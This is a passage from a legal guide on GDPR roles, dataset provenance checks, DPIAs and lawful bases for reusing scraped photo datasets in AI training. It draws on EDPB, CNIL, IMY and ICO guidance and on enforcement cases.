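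| A platform hosts datasets | It only stores files for uploaders, or it also publishes them for its own purposes | Processor, or joint controller with the uploader | Article 28 contract or Article 26 arrangement |

Every controller in the table also needs its own lawful ground, its own notice to data subjects and, in most cases, its own record of processing under Article 30. A contract with another organisation does not replace any of these.

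### Data that already exists

A company that trains a model on its own customers' data is the sole controller, as in the CNIL's example of a streaming platform. The EDPB's draft guidelines on web scraping cover only data from outside the organisation, so they exclude this case, but the EDPB adds that data protection law still applies to it.

The EDPB's draft takes the same position on ready-made datasets as France's regulator, the CNIL. It proposes that the scraper and the AI developer are in principle each responsible for their own separate processing, and that the scraper is not responsible for the reuse. The CNIL applies this rule to any publisher of personal data, whether or not it scraped the data. In its example, a public administration releases property data for free reuse, and a company turns the data into a training set for predicting property developments in an area. Each is responsible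 for its own processing, "provided that these two processings are independent".

That condition limits the rule. If the French company had found the university's photos online after their release, the two would clearly be independent controllers. If it had paid for the project and asked the university to collect more photos of elderly people, it would have helped decide whose data the university collected. The company could then be a joint controller of the collection, even though it later downloaded the dataset from the same public page as everyone else.

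The university and the company are separately responsible, so a legal basis that is sound for the university's research dataset may not extend to the company's commercial product.

The EDPB's draft gives guidance for buying an already scraped dataset from a data broker, which it names as a typical situation, but it does not address the role of brokers who scrape data and hold it for others without intending to train models themselves. Such a broker will normally be a controller under the general definition, since it decides what to collect and whom to sell it to. The draft leaves open how precisely a broker must define its purpose when it does not know what its customers will build, whether an interest in selling the data can justify collecting it, and how the broker should inform the people whose data it collects. The answers also matter to buyers, because they affect whether the dataset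 was lawful when it was sold.

The CNIL's *AI system development* (2026), a summary of its recommendations, covers third parties that pass on datasets for reuse. A third party that collected data to build AI training sets needs a legitimate purpose and a legal basis for passing the data on, and it must inform people and handle their requests. If it collected the data for another purpose, it must first check that passing it on is compatible with that purpose. The CNIL also recommends an agreement between the seller and the reuser, which makes it easier to check where the data came from.

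Neither regulator discusses brokers that adapt an existing dataset for a customer. Suppose a broker sells the French company an existing collection and scrapes another 50,000 portraits to meet the company's specification. The Court usually assesses each operation separately, which suggests that the broker remains sole controller for building the original collection and that the additional scraping needs its own analysis.

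The draft guidelines also cover scraping only when a private entity does it. If the university is a public body, they cover the company's reuse but not the university's scraping.

### Scraping to order and scraping together

Under the EDPB's draft, an organisation that scrapes data may be a processor if it creates a training dataset on a developer's behalf and follows documented instructions, particularly about the sources and categories of data. The developer is then generally the controller. The EDPB writes only that the scraper "may be regarded" as a processor, so a contract containing such instructions does not guarantee that status.

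The French company's instructions have to specify the essential means. The company might tell the scraper to collect captioned street photos from four named websites, exclude pages aimed at children, and delete its copies on delivery. The scraper could still choose its own software and the order it visits pages in. If the company only asked for "two million good photos", the scraper would have to decide which sources to use and whose photos to collect, and it would be hard to describe the scraper as working on instructions.

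The draft's only example on roles concerns joint control. Two organisations decide together to develop an AI model and jointly set the criteria for collecting the data. They agree that one will scrape the web and create the datasets, and the other will train the model on them. The EDPB considers them jointly responsible for both the scraping and the development, although each carries out only one of the two.

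This result depends on the two organisations' joint decision to build the model as well as on their shared criteria. If two competitors agreed on criteria, split the cost of one scrape and then each trained its own model, they would be joint controllers for the scrape, but *Fashion ID* suggests that each would be solely responsible for its own training. To limit its responsibility in this way, an organisation should keep the later decisions separate in practice as well as in the contract.

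### Fine-tuning somebody else's model

The French company took an existing model and trained it further on photos it had selected. The CNIL classifies a developer in this position as a controller, as long as it pursues its own purpose and determines the essential means. If the company downloads the model and trains it on its own machines, the model's original developer plays no part in the fine-tuning.

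The roles are harder to assign when the company sends its photos to the model's owner, who does the fine-tuning. Regulators in Sweden, the United Kingdom and France have considered such arrangements, and they differ on how to assign the roles when the customer gives little instruction.

Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, worked through the question with Eggsplain, a Swedish company that supplies servers and an app store of AI applications based on other developers' models. The result of the three-month pilot is IMY's *Ansvarsroller enligt GDPR vid finjustering av AI-applikationer* (2026), whose title means "Roles of responsibility under the GDPR when fine-tuning AI applications". It distinguishes four situations:

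- If the supplier passes on an application without adapting it and handles no personal data when the customer uses it, the supplier normally has no GDPR role in that use. It may still be a controller for its own customer accounts and invoices.
- If the supplier fine-tunes a model on its own initiative, to sell to many customers, it is normally the controller.
- If it fine-tunes for one customer, the customer is normally the controller and the supplier a processor. The customer sets the purpose, selects or provides the training data, and decides what the model should be optimised for. The supplier can choose tools, working methods and some technical settings.
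- If supplier and customer decide together why and how to develop the application further, they are probably joint controllers.

Roles can change during a project. A supplier might fine-tune a model as a processor and later agree with the customer to develop the result into a product for others. IMY assesses that later work separately, so the original contract does not determine who is responsible for it. IMY follows the EDPB's division on essential means, not the wording of the CNIL's English page.

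The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) finds joint control more readily. Its August 2024 consultation, *Generative AI fifth call for evidence*, considers a developer, A, that fine-tunes its model on customer data from a client, B. A is a processor if B has meaningful influence over the overarching decisions during fine-tuning. Otherwise, A and B may be joint controllers. The ICO reasons that A has already chosen the training data, the architecture and the settings that govern learning, and that these choices partly determine how the model will later process data. If B cannot understand or change them, it may have little real control, especially with a "closed-access" model, whose inner workings the developer does not release.

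Technology companies objected. According to the ICO's *Allocating controllership across the generative AI supply chain*, which reports on the 16 responses, developers accepted that they were controllers when developing their models but not when clients used them. A trade body warned that the stronger party to a joint arrangement could push duties onto the weaker one, and that people might wait longer for answers to access requests. The ICO kept its position, replying that joint controllers need not have equal responsibility and that their agreement can set out who does what.

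The French regulator, the CNIL, takes a different approach. In its summary, it treats an AI supplier as a processor if the customer determines the purpose, the means and the techniques. If the customer only sets a goal and the supplier designs the system, the supplier is a controller. Read literally, this would make few suppliers processors, because few customers dictate techniques.

IMY's approach fits the EU case law best. Under Article 4(7), a joint controller must help determine the purposes as well as the means, and a supplier does not acquire a purpose of its own just because its client understands the technology poorly. The EDPB likewise lets a processor choose its methods. The ICO applies the UK GDPR, a separate law with nearly the same definitions, so its position does not bind anyone under the EU regulation. That position may also change, because the ICO (2026) announced in May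 that it would develop a code of practice on AI during 2026/27.

The ICO does identify a real weakness in many contracts, though. A customer that does not know which of its records the supplier uses, or how long the supplier stores them, has hardly instructed it on either. A customer that wants its supplier to be a processor should specify in writing the data, the purpose, the storage period and the tests for the finished model. That would satisfy IMY and largely satisfy the ICO and the CNIL.

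### Labelling firms, hosts and platforms

The CNIL's *Annotating data* says that annotation generally has the same purpose as the processing it supports. A labelling firm therefore seldom has a purpose of its own, and one that tags photos for the French company normally acts on the company's behalf.

Some suppliers are not even processors. IMY finds that a supplier that sells, leases or installs a server normally has no GDPR role. If the supplier also moves the customer's databases, user accounts or logs to the new server, it may be a processor for that task. IMY also treats an IT consultant who works in a public authority's system under the authority's direction as part of the authority's organisation. The consultant's employer may have no role if it has no access to the data and makes no decisions about it. By the same reasoning, a firm that lent the French company two annotators to work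 in the company's own system, under the company's managers, might not need an Article 28 contract, but it would need one if it received the photos on its own servers.

IMY found that an app store had no role under the GDPR because it distributed software and handled no personal data when customers used it. Dataset platforms should not rely on this finding. A dataset with identifiable faces contains personal data, so a platform that stores and transmits it is processing personal data. Whether the platform does so as a processor or as a controller remains an open question.

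After *Russmedia*, a platform's own terms and design are important evidence of whether it is a controller. Greenberg Traurig sees the judgment as a sign of a wider tendency to treat platforms as controllers when their terms or design point to a more than passive role. In 2024 the ICO asked for evidence on how platforms that distribute openly released models and training data classify themselves, but its consultation response did not settle the matter.

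### What an Article 28 contract must contain

Before signing the contract, the controller has to check that the processor offers sufficient guarantees. The EDPB (2022) mentions the processor's expertise, reliability and resources, and whether it follows an approved code of conduct or certification scheme. The contract must be binding and in writing, which includes electronic form.

Article 28(3) requires it to describe the subject matter, duration, nature and purpose of the processing, the type of personal data, the categories of data subjects, and the controller's obligations and rights. It must also oblige the processor to:

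- process the data only on the controller's documented instructions, including for transfers outside the EU, unless EU or national law requires something else;
- make sure that everyone who handles the data is bound to confidentiality;
- take the security measures that Article 32 requires;
- hire another processor only with the controller's written authorisation, and pass on the same data protection obligations;
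- help the controller to answer data subjects' requests;
- help with security, breach notifications and impact assessments;
- delete or return the data at the end of the service, as the controller chooses, and delete existing copies unless the law requires storage;
- provide the information needed to demonstrate compliance, and allow audits.

The EDPB expects a contract to give details of the actual job, so copying this list into it is not enough. For the French company's labelling firm, the deletion clause should mention tagged photos, backups and any samples the firm set aside to train or test its staff. Otherwise the firm could return the original photos and keep the more valuable tagged ones.

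### What an Article 26 arrangement must contain

Joint controllers have more freedom over the form of their arrangement. Article 26 requires them to decide transparently who is responsible for which GDPR duties, especially for answering data subjects and giving them the information in Articles 13 and 14. They need no arrangement for duties that EU or national law already divides between them. The arrangement must reflect the parties' real roles and may name a contact point. In the EDPB's example of the shared AI project, the scraper could handle objections before collection and the developer could handle requests about the model, with one address for both.

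Article 26(2) does not specify where or when joint controllers must make the "essence" of their arrangement available to data subjects. The Higher Regional Court in Düsseldorf has asked the Court of Justice about this in Case C-287/26. In the dispute, a German debt collection association sued a lawyer who advertised on the legal directory anwalt.de. The association said that his profile page neither contained the essence of his arrangement with the directory nor linked to it, and he argued that he only had to provide it on request (PPC Land, 2026).

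Four German regulators, led by the authority in North Rhine-Westphalia, consider it sufficient to provide the information on request. They point out that Article 26(2) does not mention publication, and that the EDPB's guidelines let joint controllers choose the method, including supplying the information on request. But a fifth reads the duty as unconditional because Article 26(2), unlike some other GDPR articles, does not expressly limit it to cases where somebody asks.

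The court asked whether, for people who visit a website through a platform, the essence of the joint controllers' arrangement must appear on that website or behind a clearly marked link. MLex's *German court refers joint data controllers’ transparency question to ECJ* (2026) reports that the question was published in the EU's Official Journal on 27 July 2026. PPC Land expected a ruling no sooner than 12 to 18 months after the April referral.

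Even a clear answer may not settle the matter for datasets, because people whose photos were scraped have usually never visited either controller's website. The argument for supplying the essence of the arrangement only on request is weaker for them, since people who do not know about a dataset cannot ask who is responsible for it. Joint controllers can easily avoid the dispute by putting a short summary of the arrangement in the dataset's public privacy notice.

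### When a processor uses the data for itself

If the labelling firm uses the French company's photos to train its own tagging model, Article 28(10) makes it the controller of that training, because it decided the purpose and means itself. It then needs a lawful basis and has to inform the people in the photos, which it has probably never prepared to do. It remains a processor for the tagging that the French company ordered.

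Firms sometimes argue that clients benefit from the improved product, as respondents to the UK consultation did for developers who improve their models with client data. The ICO rejected this argument. A developer that processes data for its own purposes is a controller, even if its clients also benefit. IMY gives the example of a supplier that analyses old support tickets, including the names and contact details in them, to improve its own customer service. The supplier is normally the controller for this analysis because it decided to do it, even though it first received the tickets to help a client.

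A client can agree to let its supplier use the data for the supplier's own purposes, but the client is then passing the data to another controller and must be entitled to do so. In the ICO's scenario, a developer that fine-tuned a model as a processor cannot train its base model on the same client's data unless the client agrees to a transfer between separate controllers. A general clause about "improving our services" is a poor substitute for a decision to make that transfer, particularly if the client does not know what the supplier will build.

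One such use came to light in France after a data breach. Mobius Solutions, an Israeli company, ran personalised advertising campaigns for the music service Deezer. In November 2022 Deezer told the CNIL that its users' data had been posted on the dark web and that Mobius, its former processor, was involved. According to the CNIL's *Data breach* (2025), investigators found that Mobius had kept a copy of the data of more than 46 million Deezer users after the contract ended, and had used Deezer's data to improve its own services. Mobius also had no record of the processing it carried out as a processor.

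Mobius replied that three employees had copied the data without its knowledge, and that improving its services could count as performing the contract. The CNIL rejected both arguments and fined the company €1 million in December 2025. PPC Land reports in *Deezer's marketing partner hit with €1 million in processor violations* that the contract had given Mobius "no rights to this data". Mobius deleted the data on 1 October 2023, almost three years after the contract ended and 11 months after the CNIL learned of the breach, according to Inside Privacy's *French CNIL Imposes €1M GDPR Fine on Israeli Ad Tech Firm*.

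The CNIL fined Mobius for breaching a processor's duties to delete the data, follow instructions and keep records. A regulator can therefore sometimes punish a processor for using a client's data without reclassifying it as a controller. The CNIL had still warned processors about reclassification in guidance from January 2022. According to datenrecht.ch's *CNIL*, the guidance starts from the principle that a processor that uses data for its own purposes becomes the responsible party, with the corresponding liability.

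Even before any leak, a long storage period in a supplier's standard terms is often a sign that the supplier wants the data for its own use. A firm that only tags photos has little reason to keep them for two years. Commenting on the EDPB's draft guidelines on roles, the industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2020) objected that storage periods are often a standard part of a processor's service and should not by themselves change its role. This is a fair point about a host that deletes backups after 30 days, if the client knows and accepts that period, because the client has then made the decision even though the host proposed it. The objection does not apply to a firm that keeps the photos after the job because it wants them for its own product.

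Clients can also ask for written confirmation of deletion, use their audit rights, and compare the supplier's record of processing with the contract. An access request from someone in the dataset can reveal the same problem. If a labelling firm finds that person's portrait on its servers a year after the project ended, it has to explain on whose instructions it kept the photo.

### The roles in the photo example

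The university and the French company are separate controllers. They need neither an Article 26 arrangement nor an Article 28 contract, because the company did not influence the university's data collection and does not work on the university's behalf.

The labelling firm is the company's processor for the tagging. The provider of the rented computers in Oregon is also a processor if it stores or processes the photos for the company. The company needs an Article 28 contract with each processor. The developer of the existing model has no role in the fine-tuning as long as the company trains its own copy. If the company instead sent the photos to the developer's fine-tuning service, it would need an Article 28 contract with the developer, or an Article 26 arrangement if the two jointly decided on the purpose and the data.

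When the company republishes the cleaned dataset, it becomes a source controller, as the university was earlier. The company is responsible for the publication, and each organisation that downloads the dataset for its own AI development also becomes a controller. A dataset platform that hosts the cleaned version may be the company's processor or a joint controller of the publication.

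## Checking where a dataset came from and what it contains

As a separate controller, the French company has to justify its own use of the university's photos, so it needs to find out how the university obtained them and what they show. Under the EDPB's draft guidelines on web scraping, a developer assessing whether its processing is lawful must consider the datasets it intends to use. The CNIL's *Ensuring the lawfulness of the data processing* (2024), a how-to sheet for organisations that reuse data in AI development, gives more practical instructions.

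### Manifestly unlawful datasets

The CNIL's basic rule is that a reuser may not use a dataset whose creation was manifestly unlawful, such as one from a data leak. If a third party supplies the dataset, the transfer must not be manifestly unlawful either. The CNIL derives the rule from Article 5(1)(a) of the GDPR, which requires lawful processing.

The CNIL forbids reuse of a dataset if the reuser "cannot ignore" that it breaches the GDPR or other law, such as the rules against hacking. This means the reuser could not credibly claim to be unaware of the problem. In France, anyone who downloads or reuses a manifestly illegal dataset also risks prosecution for concealment, an offence similar to handling stolen goods.

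The organisation that put a dataset online is primarily responsible for checking that it could lawfully do so, and a reuser does not have to repeat all of that organisation's legal work. In its January 2026 summary, the CNIL describes four checks as "generally sufficient" for reuse in AI training, provided that the reuser follows its other recommendations. But if anyone, including people in the dataset, reports that the data may be unlawful, the reuser must investigate further.

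### The four checks

The organisation first checks whether the dataset's description states where the data came from. "Photos from the web" would be too vague, because it could describe public pages or a stolen archive.

The reuser should then check that the dataset is not manifestly the result of a crime, and that no authority has publicly imposed a sanction requiring its deletion or banning its further use. The dataset's own page may not mention such problems, so the reuser should also search regulators' decisions and news reports. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) reports that LAION-5B, a collection of 5 billion image-text pairs, went offline in December 2023 after a researcher found child sexual abuse material in it. Its developers released a version without the detected links in August 2024. The reuser should therefore record which version of a dataset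 it holds, since anyone still training on the LAION-5B copy withdrawn in 2023 would struggle to claim they did not know about the problem.

Next, there must be no clear doubt that the dataset is lawful. The CNIL wants enough documentation of how the data was collected, particularly if the data is so intrusive that processing it would require consent. Recordings from inside people's homes would raise clear doubt if the dataset's description did not mention consent. The CNIL would accept a pseudonymised dataset that contains no sensitive data and consists of information people had originally made public themselves on an identified website.

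Finally, the reuser should check for sensitive data, such as health data or political opinions, and for data about criminal offences. The presence of either does not automatically rule out reuse, but it calls for further checks. For sensitive data, the reuser should mainly confirm that people gave explicit consent or clearly made the data public themselves. For data about offences, a French reuser should check that the French Data Protection Act allows the use.

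A dataset can pass these checks even if its creator made some mistakes. The CNIL accepts that certain failures by the source controller do not "systematically and irreparably" affect the reuser's processing, and that a dataset with minor illegalities remains usable if the reuse itself complies with the GDPR. It gives no examples of minor illegalities, but an outdated contact address in a university's privacy notice would plausibly count. Unlike a theft of the data, the company can remedy that error by giving people the correct details in its own notice.

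### Why buyers have to ask more

The same four checks apply to a dataset from a broker or another known supplier. A buyer has less excuse for remaining in doubt because, as the CNIL reasons, a reuser in contact with its supplier can ask. Someone who downloads an old dataset from an abandoned web page may not have that option.

French decisions about advertising show that a supplier's general assurance is not enough. The CNIL's *Deliberation of the Restricted Committee No SAN-2024-004 of 4 April 2024* (2024) concerned a retailer of telecommunications equipment that bought files of prospective customers and sent them about 1.4 million text messages in a year. The brokers had collected the data through entry forms for online competitions, and the CNIL's rapporteur objected that the forms strongly encouraged people to agree to the transfer of their data. The retailer relied on its contract with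 a supplier, but the CNIL's sanctions committee said that the supplier's contractual obligations could not release the retailer from its own liability as controller. The committee also cited its 2022 decision that a broker's simple promise to comply with the GDPR was insufficient.

Some buyers make checks but don't act promptly on the results. According to the CNIL's *Data brokers* (2025), Solocal Marketing Services bought similar data from brokers, and its contractual requirements and the checks it claimed to have made were "clearly insufficient". After finding that one supplier could not prove consent, Solocal kept using that supplier's data for almost 17 months. The CNIL fined Solocal €900,000.

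Both companies needed consent because French law requires it for advertising by text message and email. The decisions apply only partly to an AI developer that relies on legitimate interest, because it does not have to prove consent. Their reasoning about responsibility still applies, because a controller remains responsible for its own processing whatever its supplier has promised.

### What the supply contract should record

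The supply contract that the CNIL recommends should record:

- the source of the data and the context in which the supplier or somebody else collected it;
- the legal basis for the original processing and, if necessary, the data protection impact assessment (DPIA);
- what people were told, especially about the purpose and the recipients;
- any guarantees that the supplier may lawfully share the data, for example because sharing is compatible with the original purpose;
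- if the reuser wants to rely on consent, how the supplier can demonstrate that consent, how it will hand over the evidence, and how the parties will preserve it.

It would also be sensible for the buyer to identify the exact version of the dataset and require the supplier to report later complaints, court cases or regulatory orders. Otherwise, the buyer might not learn of a problem it would have to investigate.

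A downloaded dataset usually comes with a licence instead of a negotiated contract. The licence may limit reuse to purposes compatible with the original one, but a permissive licence does not prove that the data is lawful, and it may not cover the data itself. CommonPool is a web-scraped dataset that its curators intended for academic research, but the licence on its table of links and captions allows commercial use. Hong and colleagues point out that this licence does not apply to the images behind the links.

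### Why a promise of consent does not prove consent

The leading French decision on proof of consent is SAN-2023-009, against the advertising company Criteo. According to the EDPB's *Personalised advertising* (2023), Criteo tracked people's browsing with a cookie placed on their devices when they visited partner websites, then used this to choose which advertisements to show them. Criteo said it relied on consent, but its contracts left its partners to collect that consent.

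Criteo had no proof of consent when the CNIL asked for it. According to the EDPB's *Summary Final Decision Art 60* (2023), the CNIL rejected the argument about contracts because a partner's duty to collect consent does not exempt the company from its own duty, under Article 7, to demonstrate that people consented. The CNIL also visited partner websites and found that some did not obtain valid consent. The clause recorded only what the partners had promised Criteo, so it was not evidence of what visitors had seen or chosen.

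In June 2023 the CNIL fined Criteo €40 million for this and other breaches. PPC Land (2026) reports that France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, upheld the whole fine on 4 March 2026. The court held that a controller must be able to prove valid consent at any time, even if a third party collected it. The privacy group noyb, one of the two complainants, confirms that Criteo lost its appeal.

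The CNIL cites the Criteo decision in its advice to reusers, although Criteo and its partners were joint controllers and the buyer and seller of a finished dataset are usually separate controllers. This difference does not help a buyer, because under Article 7 whichever controller relies on consent must be able to prove it.

Criteo later improved its checks on partners. According to the EDPB, it began auditing them in 2020, required them by contract to provide proof of consent, and ended its contract with one that did not comply. A developer buying voice recordings from paid volunteers could similarly ask for the consent form, the date of each agreement and a code linking each agreement to its recording. It could then check a random sample before paying for the full set.

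### When a DPIA is needed

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before processing that is likely to result in a high risk to people. The CNIL strongly recommends one for AI development, especially when a project meets two of five criteria: sensitive data, large-scale collection of personal data, data about vulnerable people such as children, combined datasets, and new or innovative technology. If there are significant risks, such as misuse, a data breach or discrimination, a DPIA is mandatory even if the project meets fewer than two criteria. The CNIL also considers one necessary in principle for systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, if their development involves personal data.

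The French company should carry out a DPIA. Its dataset contains 300,000 identifiable faces, which is personal data on a large scale, and some of the faces probably belong to children. It is debatable whether fine-tuning an existing model still counts as innovative, but the company should carry out the DPIA even if that criterion is not met.

Under Article 35(7), a DPIA must describe the processing, assess its necessity and proportionality and the risks to people, and set out measures against those risks. The company can use the source checks and any supply contract to write the description, and what it finds in the photos to assess necessity and risk. The filters it applies belong among the measures. The CNIL's list of AI risks includes the extraction of personal data from the finished system, employees' misuse of the training data, false content about real people, and data poisoning, in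 which an attacker plants harmful examples in a training set.

Inspecting the photos is itself processing, so the DPIA has to start before the company looks at them. The company can write a first version from the university's documentation, download a small sample to a restricted server, and revise the assessment before it downloads the rest. If it already knows what the model will be used for, the CNIL recommends a single DPIA for development and deployment. The developer of a general-purpose model can assess only the development phase, and should give the result to the model's users for their own assessments.

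### What auditors found in CommonPool

DataComp CommonPool shows how much personal data can remain in a dataset after its curators try to protect people's privacy. The curators published it in April 2023 as a table of 12.8 billion image links and captions taken from web archives covering 2014 to 2022. Hong and colleagues report more than 2 million downloads of CommonPool and its related datasets.

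The auditors examined the small version of CommonPool, a random sample of 12.8 million entries, or 0.1 per cent of the full dataset. When they downloaded it in April 2025, 21.4 per cent of the links failed. They extracted text from the images, searched that text and the captions using keywords and Presidio, Microsoft's tool for detecting personal data, and checked possible matches by hand.

They found credit cards with security codes, driving licences, US social security numbers, passports and birth certificates. They did not estimate how many identity documents the full dataset contains. Presidio flagged about 4,100 possible government identifiers in the captions alone, but many of its detections were false, so this is not a count of documents.

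The figures for CVs are more reliable. A keyword search found 3,770 possible CVs and cover letters, of which 3,634 could still be downloaded. The auditors removed illegible, irrelevant and obviously fake documents, leaving 805. They then looked for online profiles or news articles that shared at least three details with each document, such as a job title or graduation year, and confirmed 168. Scaling this up gives an estimate of 136,000 to 200,000 CVs and cover letters of people with a public online presence. Some of the documents disclosed disabilities, criminal records or the birth dates of applicants' children.

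CommonPool's curators used a detection program called SCRFD to mark faces, and the download script blurs the marked areas unless the user turns blurring off. To test the detection, the auditors ran Amazon's face detector, Rekognition, on 100,000 random images. Rekognition found faces in 1,445 images where SCRFD had found none. Manual inspection confirmed human faces in 854 of these; the others were drawings or false alarms. From this, the auditors estimated that SCRFD had missed all the faces in 100 to 119 million images across the dataset.

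Most of the missed faces covered fewer than 400 square pixels, about 20 by 20, so many would be hard to recognise. However, 52 of the 854 images also included a name and 48 showed a child. The true number of missed faces could be higher, since the auditors counted only faces that Rekognition had found. The marked areas also create a risk, because anyone can use them to cut out the faces instead of blurring them.

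The audit also covered metadata in the image files, which blurring does not remove. Cameras can record where someone took a photo, and CommonPool's download tool extracts this information. The auditors checked 5,000 images with location tags. Of these, 28.6 per cent contained precise coordinates, and about 6 per cent of those also contained a full name.

A reuser should have expected some of these findings, because the curators warned in their documentation that sensitive data was "highly likely". That warning alone would trigger the CNIL's advice to make further checks. A reuser of CommonPool also has to fetch the images from the original websites, so the reuser is itself scraping the web. The EDPB advises scrapers to exclude websites that clearly oppose scraping, for example through a robots.txt file, which sets out what automated programs may visit. CommonPool's tool did not follow these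 files at the time of the audit.

### Reducing the data after collection

Data minimisation, the principle in Article 5(1)(c), limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose. It does not forbid large training sets. A reuser who receives a finished dataset can no longer influence what somebody else collected, but the EDPB's draft includes several steps that it can still take:

- filter out data with a recognisable format, such as telephone or social security numbers;
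- replace some or all real data with synthetic data, where feasible;
- anonymise the data or, if that is not feasible, pseudonymise it, for example by putting placeholders where names appeared;
- delete or anonymise unnecessary personal data as soon as possible;
- delete special categories of data, such as health data, as soon as it identifies them;
- remove duplicates, which helps limit the risk that the model memorises particular records;
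- check formats and random samples for accuracy, and keep a record of the collection date.

The CNIL's *Development of AI Systems*, a checklist for developers, adds less drastic options, such as keeping an age range instead of a date of birth. The CNIL also asks developers to justify the number of people in the dataset and how far back the data goes. It applies minimisation to labels as well. If the university had tagged each face with an estimated age that the company's model does not need, the company should delete the tags.

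Automatic filters need testing because they can miss personal data or flag the wrong text. A search for number patterns cannot find a passport number in a photo unless another program first extracts the text, and Presidio flagged random strings of digits as identification numbers. The CommonPool curators tested their own face detector and found that it detected about 90.5 per cent of faces. If the French company's 300,000 portraits each showed one face and its tool performed equally well, about 28,500 faces would remain unblurred. Incomplete filtering may also lead models to memorise the personal data that remains, as happened in recent work that Hong and colleagues mention.

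### Can anybody vet billions of records?

The EDPB concludes that a controller that obtains scraped data must meet the principle of accountability, the duty in Article 5(2) to demonstrate compliance. It acknowledges that the controller may struggle to determine exactly what personal data it holds and about whom, and that it is "not obvious" how to meet the principle. Developers can fairly object that nobody can read billions of records. The auditors of CommonPool had to confine themselves to a thousandth of the dataset, and even then they could not examine every entry.

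The draft does not explain how much checking is enough. Article 24 helps somewhat by requiring measures appropriate to the scope and risks of the processing. Although a reuser cannot show that it has looked at every record, it can document how it drew its samples, what it found, how often its filters failed and what it did about the failures. The CommonPool audit shows that a small research team can produce such evidence for a very large dataset.

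A reuser should openly state the limits of its sampling. If a share *p* of the records contains passports, the chance of finding none in a random sample of *n* records is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. So if the French company checked a random sample of 3,000 photos and found no passport, it could be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 0.1 per cent of the dataset contained one. In a collection of 2 million photos, that could still mean 2,000 passports. Finding rare but serious material therefore requires targeted searches as well as random samples.

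The objection is a persuasive reason not to require a guarantee that no passport remains in the dataset, but it does not excuse a reuser who made no checks. The size of a dataset is also partly the developer's choice. If 50 million images would be enough for the model, the developer cannot justify weak checks by saying it downloaded 12.8 billion.

### The checks in the photo example

Suppose the university names the photo-sharing site in its description, gives the collection dates and explains that its program visited only public albums. The French company searches for court rulings, regulatory decisions and reports of a leak, and finds none. The documentation raises no clear doubt but does not mention sensitive data, so the company has to check for that itself. It saves the web page and its search results for the DPIA.

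The company then downloads 3,000 random photos to a restricted server. Six show identity documents, which suggests about 4,000 in the full dataset, though a sample this small gives only a rough figure. Some captions mention illnesses, and many files contain coordinates. The project may still go ahead. The company can remove the location data from every file, search the images and captions for documents and health information, and delete what it finds. If the model does not need faces, the company should leave out the portraits or at least blur the faces. It then draws a new sample to check what the searches missed before it sends any photos to the labelling firm.

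The project should stop if the dataset instead turns out to contain stolen photos that the university cannot identify. For example, an employee notices that several hundred photos come from albums marked "friends only". The photo-sharing site confirms that an intruder copied these albums in a data breach. The university admits that it added files from an online archive without checking their origin, and it cannot say which of the 2 million photos came from the breach.

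The company now knows that its dataset was built partly from a leak, which is the CNIL's example of manifest unlawfulness. It should not train on the photos, pass them to the labelling firm or publish a cleaned version. Blurring the faces would not change how the university obtained the images, and deleting the several hundred known photos would not be enough because nobody can identify the others. The company should restrict access to its copy, take legal advice on deleting it, and look for another dataset. If the university later managed to separate the stolen albums and document the remaining photos, the company could assess that smaller collection.

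## Finding a lawful ground for the reuse

Even if the French company's checks turn up nothing that stops it from using the university's photos, it still needs a lawful ground of its own. People often confuse this requirement with the compatibility test in Article 6(4), which determines whether a controller may use data for a purpose other than the one it collected them for. The legal basis comes from Article 6(1), which lists six, including consent and legitimate interest. A bank that trains a fraud detector on its customers' old payments probably has a compatible purpose, but it still has to name a legal basis. A developer that buys the same records may have an arguable legitimate interest, even though the bank should never have sold them because the sale was incompatible with running people's accounts.

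### Who has to test compatibility

The CNIL requires a compatibility test when the controller that collected the data decides to reuse them for a purpose it had neither planned nor told people about at collection. Publishing the data, or sharing them for somebody else's purposes, counts as reuse. For example, a streaming platform must carry out the test if it decides to train a recommendation system on viewing history that it began collecting three years earlier, unless it told subscribers about this purpose from the start. The test is also unnecessary if people consent to the new purpose or if EU or national law provides for it.

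In the photo example, the university must run the test if it collected the photos for its own research and only later decided to release them. The company first collects the photos when it downloads them, so on the CNIL's reading it has no earlier purpose of its own to compare with the new one. Article 6(4) does not expressly limit the test to a single controller, and someone could argue that the original purpose still applies when the data are passed on. The CNIL's reading is more practical, since the university knows why it collected the photos and the company may not. The company would have to run the test if it later used the photos for a purpose it had not announced, such as developing a face recognition product.

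Article 6(4) lists five factors, which apply to the university's release as follows:

- The link between the purposes. Studying image recognition is close to helping other researchers study it, but a long way from supplying any company that wants pictures of faces.
- The context, especially what people could expect from their relationship with the controller. The people who uploaded their holiday albums had no relationship with the university.
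- The nature of the data. Some of the faces belong to children, and some captions mention illnesses.
- The possible consequences. The university cannot recall the photos once strangers have copied them.
- The safeguards. Blurring the faces before release would help, and the CNIL accepts that a licence can keep later reuse compatible with the research purpose.

The list is open-ended, and no single factor decides the result. Releasing blurred photos to research groups would probably be compatible, but releasing 300,000 clear faces with no limit on their use probably would not. If the university's licence allows only research, a company that ignores that limit removes the condition that made the release compatible.

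Much of the confusion between compatibility and legal basis comes from Recital 50, under which a compatible further use needs no legal basis separate from the one that allowed the collection. The CNIL nevertheless expects the controller to identify a valid legal basis for each reuse and to inform people of the new purpose. The difference is small for a controller that reuses its own data, because the original basis will often support the new use as well. The French company took no part in the collection, so it has no earlier basis to extend.

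### Research datasets in commercial hands

The GDPR treats further processing for scientific research or statistics as compatible with the original purpose if the controller applies the safeguards in Article 89, such as pseudonymisation. The CNIL adds that the controller must not use the processing to make decisions about the people in the data. EU or national law may also limit some of these people's rights when their data is used for research.

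A company can do research in this sense. Recital 159 includes applied and privately funded research, and the CNIL looks for the aim of producing new knowledge by scientific method. A company that wants to rely on these rules should also check its project against the EDPB's Guidelines 1/2026 on scientific research. For the CNIL, a statistical purpose means producing aggregated, anonymous figures for their own sake, so using statistical techniques to train a model does not qualify.

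These privileges depend on the purpose, so they do not carry over when a research dataset is reused for other ends. The CNIL accepts two routes for such reuse. The controller can either anonymise the data first or ensure that the new use is compatible with the original one and meets all the ordinary requirements, including a legal basis and notice to the people concerned, without the research derogations. For example, even if a university could lawfully refuse an access request because answering it would have seriously impaired a study, a company that reuses the data to sell an app cannot refuse the same person for that reason. Without this rule, companies could avoid honouring people's rights by having universities collect the data.

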